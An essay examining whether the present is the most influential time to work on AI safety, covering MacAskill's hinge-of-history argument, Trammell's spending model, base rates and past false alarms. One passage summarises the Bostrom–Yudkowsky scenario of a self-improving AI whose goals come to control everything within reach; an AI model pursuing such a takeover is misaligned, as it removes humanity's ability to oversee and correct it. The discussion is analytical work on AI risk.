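# Is now the most influential time to work on AI safety? The inductive argument against, and the replies

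## What it means for a time to be influential

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Anyone who wants to help has to choose when as well as how. A researcher can work on the problem this year, or spend the year on a doctorate or on teaching students who will work on it five years from now. A donor can pay for research today, or invest the money and pay for more research later. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people have become better able to shape the long-run future as knowledge has grown, and that knowledge will keep growing, so the most influential people are probably still to come. If that holds for AI safety, a good deal of the effort that now goes into the problem itself should go into saving money and training people for later.

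Real donors and researchers face this choice. Jeff Kaufman, who usually donates 50% of his income each year, wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that he was thinking of dipping into his savings to give more. Many employees of the AI company Anthropic sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Kaufman expected that they would soon have a lot of money to give, which would make his own later donations matter less. The philosopher Toby Ord leaned the other way about labour in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He judged that people working on the AI transition probably underrate projects that pay off only after some years, such as finishing a PhD or training promising students in AI safety. He held this view even though he gave about a one in five chance that AI transforms the world within five years, and granted that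 safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tests a claim much stronger than anything a donor needs to believe. The claim comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because people are gaining the power to transform themselves and their surroundings faster than ever, and because their descendants could spread through the galaxy if humanity survives the next few centuries. He went further in a 2015 talk, saying that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, since only humans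 could start a civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and they could also end it. MacAskill notes that Parfit never argued for these claims in his published work. Parfit gave one reason in the talk, that humanity will be harder to destroy once it has settled other planets.

### Two definitions

MacAskill chose a meaning of "the most important time in history" that would help longtermists decide whether to spend or save. Longtermists hold that effects on the very long-run future matter most in judging what to do.

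MacAskill's first definition, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), compares two times. The first is more influential than the second if and only if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first than to one living at the second. The recipient must spend the unit on direct work, meaning work on the problem itself, and may not invest it. Dollars are a poor unit for comparisons across centuries, so he suggested one megajoule of stored, usable energy, which might take the form of grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

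The later work, which became a book chapter in 2022, replaces the ranking with a quantity. It defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at that time. This is more useful than a ranking because one can compare it with a rate of return to judge whether now is influential enough to justify spending.

MacAskill fits the quantity into a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which three things determine how much good a donor does at a time: the amount spent, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities that happen to exist. With the functional form that economists usually choose, an amount *x* spent at time *t* does this much good:

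h(t) × x^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here η, assumed to be between 0 and 1, measures how fast returns diminish, and h(t) is the scale factor, which MacAskill identifies with influentialness. If η is 0.5, four times the spending does twice the good, and an extra dollar added to the larger sum does half as much good as one added to the smaller sum, even though h(t) is the same. So in a crowded field, the scale factor can be high while the value of one more dollar is low. Which of the two "influential" refers to is one of several ambiguities in the definition. The 2019 wording, which refers to one extra unit, better fits the value of one more dollar, and that is also what a donor or researcher deciding at the margin needs to know.

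MacAskill adds that, strictly, influentialness belongs to a person at a time. A rural farmer in the Central African Republic may be alive when the best opportunities ever to protect the future exist, but have no access to them. So someone with resources has to consider whom to give them to as well as when.

### What the definition counts

Influentialness depends on what someone could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines a person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to talk him out of entering politics, but did not take it. That person was highly influential even though they changed nothing. Similarly, a year in which almost nobody worked on AI safety could still have been very influential.

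How influential a time is also depends on what people know, and most of the later dispute is about this. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of finding out about it. He calls such a time *pivotal*, because a great deal depended on it, but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected good. A time can therefore fail to be influential because there is little to be done or because nobody alive understands what to do. In his 2019 post, MacAskill raises the possibility that the present is a time of the second kind. A transformation of the world that people could in principle steer may be under way, but they may predict the effects of their actions so badly, or be so confused about what is valuable, that they would do better to leave their resources to wiser people at a less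 pivotal moment.

The expectations in "expected good" are those of the person deciding today, even when later people will know more. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information. Suppose you have a 60% chance of making the right decision about some resources, and the right decision is worth 1 unit of value and the wrong one nothing. Evidence that raised your chance to 80% would raise your expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, so you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to get it. Similarly, if someone in the future has an 80% chance of deciding well and you have 60%, you should hand the resources over to them, even at an expected loss of up to 0.2 units. The handover is therefore worth making as long as the chance that the resources never arrive is below one in four, since three quarters of 0.8 is 0.6.

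The same arithmetic applies when later people may have different options. Suppose your best option today is worth 1. If a future person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, passing the resources on is worth 1.25, so you should pass them on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, passing them on is worth 0.65, so you should spend them yourself. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to treat future people this way, as machines that convert resources into good outcomes. It still seems right for the narrow purpose of deciding who should hold the money.

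MacAskill's measure of influence excludes the good people do by investing. Otherwise earlier people would almost automatically count as more influential, because whenever a later generation had better opportunities, an earlier one could invest, hand over a larger sum, and get the credit. So when MacAskill says that people in the past were less influential, he means that they could do less good by spending directly. He could still accept that someone who saved in 1600, and whose savings somehow reached us intact, might have done more good than anyone. He also counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment.

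A person's influence is also easy to confuse with the importance of the period they live in. In MacAskill's example, the 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so each of them could have had a larger share in what happened. A longtermist might therefore have done more good with a given sum in the 17th century, even though less was at stake overall. Similarly, someone can believe that the 2030s will decide how the AI transition goes and still believe that an hour of safety work was worth more in 2015, when very few people were doing any.

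### The hinge of history hypothesis

MacAskill states the hypothesis as follows: of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, those alive now are among the very most influential. "Among the very most" is vague, and he suggests it could mean "among the million most influential people ever".

MacAskill's version of the claim is bolder than Parfit's because it is about people living today, whereas Parfit wrote about the next few centuries. MacAskill uses the shorter period because a donor has grounds to save whether the peak is a hundred or a thousand years away. We have grounds to spend now only if our own lifetimes are far more influential than the times after our deaths. In 2019 MacAskill thought that longtermists generally gave the claim more than a 10% chance of being true of the present century, and that many he knew would say more than 30%.

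Greg Lewis, a reader of the 2019 post, objected that donors only need to compare the present with times their resources can reach. They can't send money to 1600, and probably can't send it a million years ahead. MacAskill accepted the point and stated a restricted version of the claim, that people alive now are among the very most influential of all those who will live over the coming 1,000 years. That period still covers billions or hundreds of billions of people. He didn't accept 1,000 years as a hard limit, since even a small chance of growing a fund for longer could be worth a great deal.

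The restricted version also explains why we need to compare our time with others, even if ours is enormously influential. If some time within reach is more influential still, resources should go to that time, however good the opportunities are today. For someone deciding about AI safety, even 1,000 years is much longer than necessary, because the realistic alternatives to working on the problem in 2026 are working on it in 2031 or 2045.

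### Why the question matters

A dollar invested at 5% a year after inflation would, in 200 years, buy what about $17,000 buys today, as Harris notes in *Summary: Are we living at the hinge of history?*. Waiting loses little in comparison if civilisation may last for billions of years, because two centuries is only a tiny fraction of the future that one hopes to improve. MacAskill concludes that longtermists have a strong reason to save, other things being equal, and that an unusually influential present could outweigh that reason.

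The case for saving depends on more than the size of the fund. If the world grows richer at the same rate, the fund buys no larger share of what goes on in it. MacAskill therefore also compares returns with growth. If a fund grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of that economy is about seven times as large after 200 years, far less than the 17,000-fold growth in the money itself. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* treats the gap between returns and growth as a condition of the whole strategy, because without that gap, giving would have to become more cost-effective over time for some other reason, which suggests a world that is getting worse. Diminishing returns further reduce the benefit of saving. If one donor paid for an entire field, and η were 0.5 as in the example above, 17,000 times the money would do about 130 times as much good.

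Some people favour waiting. Investing money in order to give it later is usually called "patient philanthropy", and the wider view that includes people and skills is called "patient longtermism". Trammell's *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) finds that when several donors fund the same public good and some are more patient than others, the more patient ones spend nothing early on and leave that to the less patient, at least in the simplest settings. But such models need an estimate of how opportunities change over time, and nobody has a good one for existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential). *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which favours waiting, concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing such risk changes over time.

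Compound interest also matters much less over the periods relevant to AI than over 200 years. At 5%, money grows by a factor of about 1.6 in ten years and 2.7 in twenty, compared with 17,000 in 200. Leaving aside diminishing returns and any risk of loss, a donor should spend now rather than wait ten years if a dollar of direct safety work does more than 1.6 times as much good today as it would then. Ordinary changes in a young field could plausibly raise or lower the value of that work by more than a factor of 1.6.

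### Two views on which now is special

One view on which the present is unusually influential is what MacAskill calls the Time of Perils view, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity entered a period of unusually high extinction risk when it invented nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will soon add to the danger. Within a few centuries, people will become wise enough to manage their technology or will have spread to other planets, and the annual risk will fall to something very low. The view depends on this fall, because if the risk stays high for good, humanity can't expect a long future, and preventing extinction this century does much less good. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to make this point, and argues that over a range of assumptions a high estimate of risk tends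 to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk will rise further in some later century, it may be better to save resources for that century. People must also be unusually able to reduce the risk now, since a danger nobody can reduce gives them no influence.

The Value Lock-In view holds that some technology will soon let the people or machines that control it keep their values in force indefinitely. In its best-known form, which comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, an AI system becomes able to improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks the system is more capable than all of humanity. Its goals then determine how everything within reach is used, unless its makers have aligned it with human values, in which case their goals do. MacAskill also gives a broader version, which he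 credits to Carl Shulman, in which the most pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motivations of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or very effective brainwashing. On this view, work done before a lock-in can still matter a lot, because it can prevent an earlier extinction or shape the values of whoever is alive at the time of lock-in. MacAskill doubted in 2019 that either view made the hinge hypothesis likely, though in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours he said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time" for AI.

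### Influentialness for AI safety

The general definition covers every way of doing good. For AI safety alone, one year is more influential than another if an extra hour of direct safety work does more good, in expectation, in the first year than in the second. The comparison is between similar workers, each with the knowledge and tools of their year, and we estimate the good using what we believe today. Direct safety work includes running experiments on how a model behaves and drafting rules for how companies test their systems. It excludes getting a degree, teaching and raising funds, which are investment. Much work is partly direct and partly investment. A doctoral student learns to do research by doing research that may be useful in itself, and an early paper can matter mainly because it persuades people to join the field.

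A donor can save a dollar for next year, but a researcher who does no safety work this afternoon can't save the afternoon. People can use today's labour later only if they first turn it into something that lasts. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) goes through the main ways of doing this.

Training is the most familiar way to invest labour. Hours spent on a degree make later working hours more productive, so it is better to train early, provided that the skill lasts and needs little upkeep. Recruiting can yield much more. Ord thought it plausible that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of labour later, because recruits recruit others in turn, at growth rates that might reach double digits per year. Growth levels off once the most easily interested people have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or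 cause it to collapse.

A person can also work for pay, invest the earnings and hire someone later. At a real return of a few per cent a year, the earnings can buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. This is the closest a person can come to saving labour for later, but it only works if there are people worth hiring then. Money alone doesn't quickly produce experienced safety researchers.

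The remaining consideration is the order in which people do things. Someone with several projects can start with those that lose least by being done early and postpone those that would gain most from better information. This also has limits, because some research has to go through many stages in order, much as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Extra workers in the last year can't make up for stages that nobody began in time. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else on his list. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how much earlier deep research on a new kind of risk would have to start.

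## The inductive argument, premise by premise

Suppose that a well-educated European living in 1600 had some money and wanted to spend it on improving the distant future. MacAskill thinks we should want this person to leave the money to us instead, because we know so much more about what would help. But people who live after us will probably know more than we do, so by the same reasoning we should leave our money to them. He sets the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

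1. The influence of comparable people has risen over time, and growing knowledge and opportunities have been the most important reason.
2. We should expect our knowledge and opportunities to continue into the future.
3. So we should expect the future people to whom we can pass resources to be more influential too.

As worded, the second premise is too weak. Knowledge could "continue" by staying at today's level for ever, and then later people would be no more influential than we are. The premise has to mean that knowledge and opportunities will continue to increase, and MacAskill's discussion of it is about continued growth. Harris's summary of the premise, that the trend will continue, is slightly different because the trend is the rise in influence itself. Someone could be sure that knowledge will keep growing and still doubt that influence will grow with it.

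The argument compares people of similar education and means who live at different times. Unlike the base-rate argument, it doesn't depend on the prior probability that our own time is special.

### The evidence from 1600, 1920 and 1970

MacAskill argues that the European of 1600 should have passed the money on, partly because this person could have done little about the distant future. The threats to human survival were mostly natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which nobody knew about or could have stopped. He gives more weight to how wrong the person's picture of the world was. Educated Europeans believed that witches could raise storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that mice came into being spontaneously in piles of straw. They had no way of knowing how long the future might be or of making a reasonable guess about how to improve it.

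He puts the most weight on the third reason, moral progress. People in 1600 thought slavery and steep social hierarchy were natural, and that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than European Christian men. A sincere altruist with those beliefs would have had very different priorities from ours, and might well have done harm.

MacAskill allows one possible exception. Someone in 1600 might have shaped the values of the time, perhaps through religious institutions, and values can last for centuries. Carl Shulman, in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, added that an altruist of that period could have helped the institutions of science and the Enlightenment grow. MacAskill replied that nobody in 1600 could have known this was a good way to influence the long-run future. Shulman answered that only a narrow circle holds longtermist views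 today, just as only a narrow circle believed in Francis Bacon's programme for science in 1600. So if we credit ourselves with the insights of a small and unusual group, we should compare ourselves with the most far-sighted people of 1600, and the gap between us and them is smaller.

MacAskill concedes that the comparison is less clear-cut for 1920 and 1970, because people could already have known about some risks from new technology. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had written about dangers from AI. MacAskill still thinks we are much better placed now. Decades ago there was little anyone could do about misaligned AI or engineered pathogens. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which asks how to value outcomes in which different numbers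 of people exist, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Without that field, MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone would reliably have put existential risk ahead of other causes.

MacAskill is more careful here in the 2022 chapter than in the 2019 post, where he wrote that even someone in 1990 lived before people became aware of risks around AI. Shulman objected that Turing, Good, John von Neumann and Marvin Minsky had all discussed the possibility of human-level AI or of global disaster, and that anyone who set out to list the ways humanity could go extinct would have found AI. MacAskill then called his original claim too strong and "probably just wrong". He remained unsure whether he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. He might have chosen something that turned out to matter less, as a group of futurists did with nanotechnology in the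 late 1980s.

Mogensen (2022) raises a different problem in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. All of the comparisons are between the present and an earlier time. They suggest that we are more influential than people in 1600, 1920 or 1970, but MacAskill gives little evidence that people in 1970 were more influential than people in 1920, or people in 1920 than people in 1600. The same evidence would fit a history in which influence stayed low for centuries and then jumped once, recently. A single jump gives much less reason than a steady climb to expect another rise. The missing comparisons are easy to make for knowledge, since an educated person in 1920 plainly knew more than one in 1600, but they are harder to make for influence, which depends on more than knowledge.

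### A check on helping one's own contemporaries

The evidence so far concerns attempts to shape the distant future, where MacAskill thinks the best opportunities usually are. As a check, he asks how well people at different times could help their contemporaries. He judges that we can do far more good for people alive today than altruists in 1970, 1920 or 1600 could do for people alive then. One might expect the opposite, because the world has become much richer and has solved many of its worst problems, so the easiest ways of helping should be gone.

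In the 1920s nobody had the technology to supply the world's poorest people with cheap life-saving medicine. By the 1970s the technology existed, and some opportunities were enormous, above all the eradication of smallpox. MacAskill argues that donors in the 1970s could not have told in advance which projects would succeed. Many aid projects of the period failed, and it took later work in epidemiology, economics and randomised trials to show more reliably what helps.

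Shulman drew the opposite lesson from smallpox, because eradicating it did far more good for the money than the health programmes that donors fund in today's more crowded field. Both men may be right about the facts, since the best project of the 1970s was probably better than anything available now, but a typical donor then was worse at finding the best project. Whether influence has risen or fallen since 1970 then depends on how much a donor's chance of picking the right project has improved, and MacAskill relies on judgement for that, not measurement. So the check supports his first premise only for people who already share his view of how badly informed past donors were.

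### Three kinds of knowledge

The 2019 post divides the growth of knowledge into three kinds. People learn more science and technology, including how to better turn resources into things they want. They learn more social science, including how to predict the long-run effects of what they do. And their values may improve. MacAskill thinks we are clearly getting better at the first two, and calls the third more contentious.

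MacAskill thinks we have a lot left to learn about both empirical and moral questions. On the empirical side, we don't know how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how large a disaster it would take to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a lesser one. We know very little about how to forecast more than a few years ahead. On the moral side, we have no good theory of how to value a tiny probability of an enormous amount of good, or of what to do if infinite amounts of good are possible. We also understand little about how to decide when we are unsure which moral view is right. Philosophers have barely started on some of these questions. MacAskill says the first modern discussion of moral uncertainty appeared in 2000, and that the subject got very little attention until around the 2010s.

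He expects the future to bring discoveries as important for altruists as the idea of AI risk was. He also expects later generations to be better at making them, with the help of better education and nutrition, more powerful computers and AI, and perhaps technologies that enhance the mind.

The gaps show that there is room to learn, as the second premise requires, but not how fast we will learn. The speed varies a lot from one gap to another. A researcher can find out within weeks whether a method for detecting deception works on a particular AI model. Testing whether a forecasting method works at a range of twenty years requires making forecasts and waiting twenty years, or finding old forecasts detailed enough to score. Whether it makes sense to wait ten years for better knowledge therefore depends partly on which gaps will have narrowed by then.

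### What if later people have different values?

MacAskill himself raises an objection to the third kind of knowledge. The Victorians understood very little about how to improve the long-run future, even by their own standards. We would do a better job of shaping it, but in line with our own values, many of which they would have hated. A Victorian could reasonably have preferred to act on Victorian values with poor information rather than hand the money to us.

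The force of this point depends on what values are. On a simple subjectivist view, it is good for me to promote whatever I happen to care about, and there is no further fact for later people to discover. Someone who holds this view has little reason to give resources to people who care about other things. They could still save, but they would have to restrict the money to their own purposes, as with the 2019 post's imagined "Victorian-values foundation", which pays out later for Victorian purposes.

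MacAskill replies that he leans towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, or towards a more sophisticated kind of subjectivism. This might hold, for instance, that what counts is what we would care about if we knew more and had thought longer. On either view we can be mistaken about what is valuable, so later people can understand it better than we do. If their values differ from ours because they have learned more, that is a reason to pass the money on to them.

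But moral realism doesn't guarantee that people will get closer to the truth. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* expresses sympathy with the idea that there is no moral progress, only moral fashion. On this view, societies nearer to us in time seem better to us because they think more like us. If so, an observer in any century would have seen the same pattern, and it isn't evidence about whether the next century will improve on this one. MacAskill can point to particular changes, such as the abolition of slavery, that are supported by arguments and look like corrections of mistakes. But in his 2019 replies to comments, he accepted that future people's morality might go astray.

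This dispute matters much less over ten years than over 400. A donor who saves for AI safety work in 2036 will give the money to people whose values are close to the donor's own, and a student who spends four years on a doctorate will use the training themselves. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the argument as it applies to AI safety. But the argument also loses the support that MacAskill thought most important in the 1600 case, because nobody expects as much moral progress in ten years as in 400. Over such a short period, almost all of the gain has to come from better science and forecasting.

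### Would this mean never acting?

If later people are always better informed, every generation seems to have a reason to pass its resources to the next, and nobody ever spends anything. MacAskill replies that this reason won't always hold, because our understanding of the world can't keep improving at the same pace forever and may already have been slowing over the last fifty years. Each generation that waits also leaves a little less future to influence. At some point the loss from waiting another generation outweighs the gain in knowledge, and once knowledge has levelled off, it may be right to spend large sums at especially pivotal moments.

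Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning makes an hour of work 8% more valuable over the next year, 7% over the year after, and so on, falling by one percentage point a year, while each year of delay reduces its value by 3%. Waiting is worthwhile for five years. In the sixth year the gain only matches the loss, and after that the loss is larger. If delay instead reduces the value by 7% a year, waiting is worthwhile for only one year. The argument therefore supports waiting only for a limited time, which depends on how fast learning slows and how much value is lost to delay.

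MacAskill takes a long view in which delay does very little harm, so he can contemplate waiting for centuries. Delay does much more harm if there is a substantial chance each year that the opportunity disappears, as many people believe about AI. His own conclusion in 2019 was less extreme than the argument might suggest. In the comments on the post, he favoured a mixed strategy, with longtermists putting a significant part of their effort into near-term work and another part into the longer term.

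### The argument written out for AI safety

MacAskill's argument is about altruists in general, who can choose among all causes. For AI safety alone, it becomes:

1. An hour of direct safety work has become more valuable over time, mainly because people have learned more about AI and have found more that they can usefully do.
2. Their knowledge and opportunities will continue to increase.
3. So an hour of direct safety work will do more good some years from now than it does today.

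Some of the original evidence carries over. MacAskill notes that researchers learned much more about what technical safety work should look like from the success of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Someone who wanted to make AI safe in 1970 had to guess what kind of system it would be, while a researcher today can experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones.

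Two steps in this version need more support than the growth of knowledge provides. The first premise assumes that gains in knowledge outweighed everything else that changed. When Shulman pressed him on this, MacAskill listed knowledge as one of several factors that determine how influential a unit of resources is. Influence rises with the number and importance of the pivotal moments that people can affect, and with their knowledge of how to affect them. It falls with the size of the population, the amount others already spend on the long-run future, and the chance that extinction or lock-in has already happened.

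In AI safety, growth in the amount of work others do can outweigh growth in knowledge. Suppose that over some period researchers learn enough to make any given amount of safety work twice as useful, while the amount of work grows tenfold. With η at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the tenfold growth cuts the value of one more hour to about 31.6% of what it was. Doubling that gives about 63%, so an extra hour is worth about a third less than before. To show that the value of an hour has risen, one has to look at the history of AI safety work and at how many people were doing it.

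MacAskill had an answer to crowding for altruists in general. Shulman argued that founding a field such as AI safety does much more good per person than adding 1% to it later. MacAskill strongly agreed, but added that, by induction, we should expect more such fields to appear, so an altruist who saves can hope to help found the next one. Someone committed to AI safety can't count on that chance. New lines of research may open within AI safety, and an early worker on one could be very influential, but a new field devoted to some other danger doesn't make an hour of AI safety work more valuable.

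The other doubtful step is the assumption that the opportunities stay open. MacAskill says that if there is nothing left to influence, people have no influence however much they know. This is a reason not to wait until a technology that may bring extinction or lock-in arrives, and it can also be a reason not to wait for better AI to do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people can't always leave the challenges created by very fast AI progress to future AI systems.

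Even if both steps hold, a researcher still has to compare direct work with investing for later. Mogensen imagines a case in which the good people can do by investing has risen exactly in step with the good they can do directly. The rising value of direct work would then give no reason to prefer saving. In AI safety, the value of an hour of teaching may also have changed, so a trend in the value of research doesn't settle whether to teach or do research this year. A donor can also gain by waiting when the value of direct work is falling, for example if it falls by 3% a year while their investments grow by 5%.

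### Extending a trend that has a known cause

The argument is inductive, but it is stronger than simply extrapolating a past trend. In the 2019 post, MacAskill says that a past rise in influence would give us some reason to expect a further rise, and a stronger reason if we understood what drives the rise and knew it would continue. He believes that we do understand the driver, which is growing knowledge, and that knowledge will keep growing because people rarely lose what they have learned and there is plenty left to find out.

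Stating the cause also lets us say when the inference would fail. It fails if the cause stops, as it would if safety researchers stopped learning anything useful from further work. It can also fail while the cause continues, if an opposing effect grows faster. For example, a company's sales may rise for years because its product keeps improving, then fall when rivals enter the market, even though the product is still improving. Similarly, crowding could reduce the value of safety work even while researchers keep learning from it.

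The inductive argument can also fail because the past record can't include extinction or lock-in. If either had happened, nobody would be in a position to pass resources forward and make comparisons with 1600, 1920 or 1970. The record can therefore show that people who were still able to act knew more than their predecessors, but not how likely people are to remain able to act.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described another way such reasoning can go wrong. He said that extending the more fundamental trends sometimes implies that broader ones will break. In January and February 2020, someone extending the general pattern of daily life would have expected it to continue as usual, while someone extending the exponential growth in coronavirus infections would have correctly expected dramatic change. The example shows that one trend's continuation can end another. MacAskill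 said he had been informally comparing the two ways of reasoning since 2017, and that extending the more fundamental trends had done better on the pandemic, solar power and AI progress. He said he wished he had kept a more formal tally, and an informal one is weak evidence about which way of reasoning is better in general.

This is especially a problem for the AI safety version of the argument. Safety researchers learn faster as AI improves, because they have more capable systems to study and better tools to study them with. The same improvement makes an hour of safety work more valuable each year, but if it leads to extinction or lock-in, it also shortens the time left to do that work.

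## Two related arguments: the odds against any one period, and past false alarms

MacAskill makes two other arguments alongside the inductive one. The first is that our period is one of an enormous number, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the most influential. The second is that people in the past also had what looked like good evidence that everything depended on them, and they were mistaken. Someone who says that earlier periods looked much like ours may mean either of these, rather than that influence has been rising. People easily confuse the three arguments because all of them are reasons to doubt that we should spend everything now, but they rest on different facts, and each can fail without the others.

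### The odds against any one person

The base-rate argument starts from Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that, before considering any evidence that sets you apart, you should reason as if you were a random member of the population. If m out of n people have some property, your starting probability of having it is m/n. In MacAskill's example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a resident's starting probability of being among its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million.

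He then estimates how many people are still to come. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even with only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each, the total would be a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing a royal flush three times in a row. MacAskill doesn't rely on the exact figure, since with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would still be one in a hundred million.

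A low starting probability doesn't settle the matter, because evidence can raise it. The Bayes factor measures by how much:

Bayes factor = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. (A footnote in the chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence, divided by the probability that it is false given the evidence. That ratio is actually the posterior odds, and MacAskill's calculations use the ordinary meaning of Bayes factor.) Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. MacAskill doubts that the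 arguments for the Time of Perils or Value Lock-In views have a Bayes factor anywhere near 10 million. They are informal arguments about future events, and he thought that few outside critics had examined them in depth.

Very large Bayes factors are not rare, though, as MacAskill's own example shows. The chance of dealing a shuffled pack in any particular order is 1 in 10^68, yet once you have looked at the cards you rightly believe that they came out in that order. He answers that the hinge of history hypothesis is "fishy" as well as improbable. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, because an unshuffled pack could easily look like that. Similarly, if we seem to be among the most influential people ever, a rival explanation is that we have reasoned badly, and that isn't wildly improbable.

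He has some reasons to take the rival explanation seriously. We can see the importance of current events much more easily than that of future events, which involve technologies nobody has thought of yet. People who want more action on extinction risk, including him, would also like others to believe the risk is high. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he also listed things people had feared too much, including trains, bicycles and many modern drugs. He called these anecdotes, and wanted someone to study how often people overreact and underreact to new technology.

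MacAskill does think the evidence should raise the starting probability a lot. We live on a single planet, where a given sum is a large share of all resources and almost anyone can reach almost anyone else. The world economy is also growing very fast, by about 3.5% a year. Even 2% a year can't last, since after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If particular inventions decide the future, people are more likely to discover one while technology is advancing quickly. So someone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to ours being among the most influential 10,000 years.

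But none of this favours the present century over the next few. Based on such considerations, MacAskill estimated in 2019 that the probability of this being the most influential century was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said this range felt "very made-up". The later chapter gives no figure, which *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* calls a shame.

The base-rate argument is much weaker over the periods that matter for AI safety. Suppose a donor can spend a sum in any one of the next twenty years. If nothing distinguishes the years, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being the best, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 19 would raise one of them to even odds. The astronomical odds against come from counting people who will live in periods the donor can't reach. Over the 1,000 years of MacAskill's restricted version, with 100 billion people, the chance of being among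 the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, which is still low but ten trillion times higher than his figure for an interstellar future.

### Past false alarms

In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states without delay, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes him as an example of how important the present seems to people living in it. The 2019 post gives a longer list of times when people would have had similar grounds for thinking their own time especially important, had they thought about it. The list includes the lifetimes of Moses, Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars.

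In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill works out what these cases imply. If people at the real hinge of history would certainly have evidence that they seem to be living at it, and people at other times have such evidence 1% of the time, the Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. The 1% figure would be right if only one century in the past 10,000 years had seemed decisive to those living in it, which MacAskill considers a conservative assumption.

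He takes a starting probability of 1 in 100,000, as if one century in 100,000 were the hinge. The people of that century see the evidence, but so do the people of about 1,000 of the others. Anyone who sees the evidence should therefore think there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that their century is the hinge. If ten of the past hundred centuries seemed decisive, the Bayes factor is 10 and the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

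The 1% is MacAskill's guess about how things might have looked, not a count of what people actually believed. Two commenters on the post discussed those beliefs, also without offering a count. One suspected that for most of history people thought the world was stagnant or moved in cycles, and that nobody could change it. If so, false alarms were rarer than the list suggests. The other replied that there have often been religious movements that expected a sudden transformation of the world, but that the idea of continuing progress is new and arrived together with real progress.

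Some of the alarms may also have been partly right. The same post lists times that could have been especially influential, including the formation of the major religions, the founding of the United States and the Second World War. MacAskill thinks that almost nobody at those times knew enough to use the opportunity, but he allows for exceptions among the American founders. John Adams expected the new institutions to last for thousands of years and concluded that it was extremely important to begin them correctly. At most one of these alarms can be true if the claim is that one's own time is the most influential ever, but many could be true if the claim is only that it is more influential than the next fifty years. A donor deciding when to pay for AI safety work needs to know how often people were wrong about the weaker claim, but MacAskill's 1% is an estimate for the stronger one.

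People have made the opposite mistake too. A commenter pointed out that Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed how many inventions were recent, but inferred that humanity was young, not that their own age was exceptional. MacAskill replied that missed alarms give us no reason to be more confident now. In fact, they lower the Bayes factor, because if people at decisive times often fail to notice, the probability of the evidence given the claim is less than 1. Turning from false alarms to the inductive argument, he added that if every generation really is more influential than the last, we should save for later ones.

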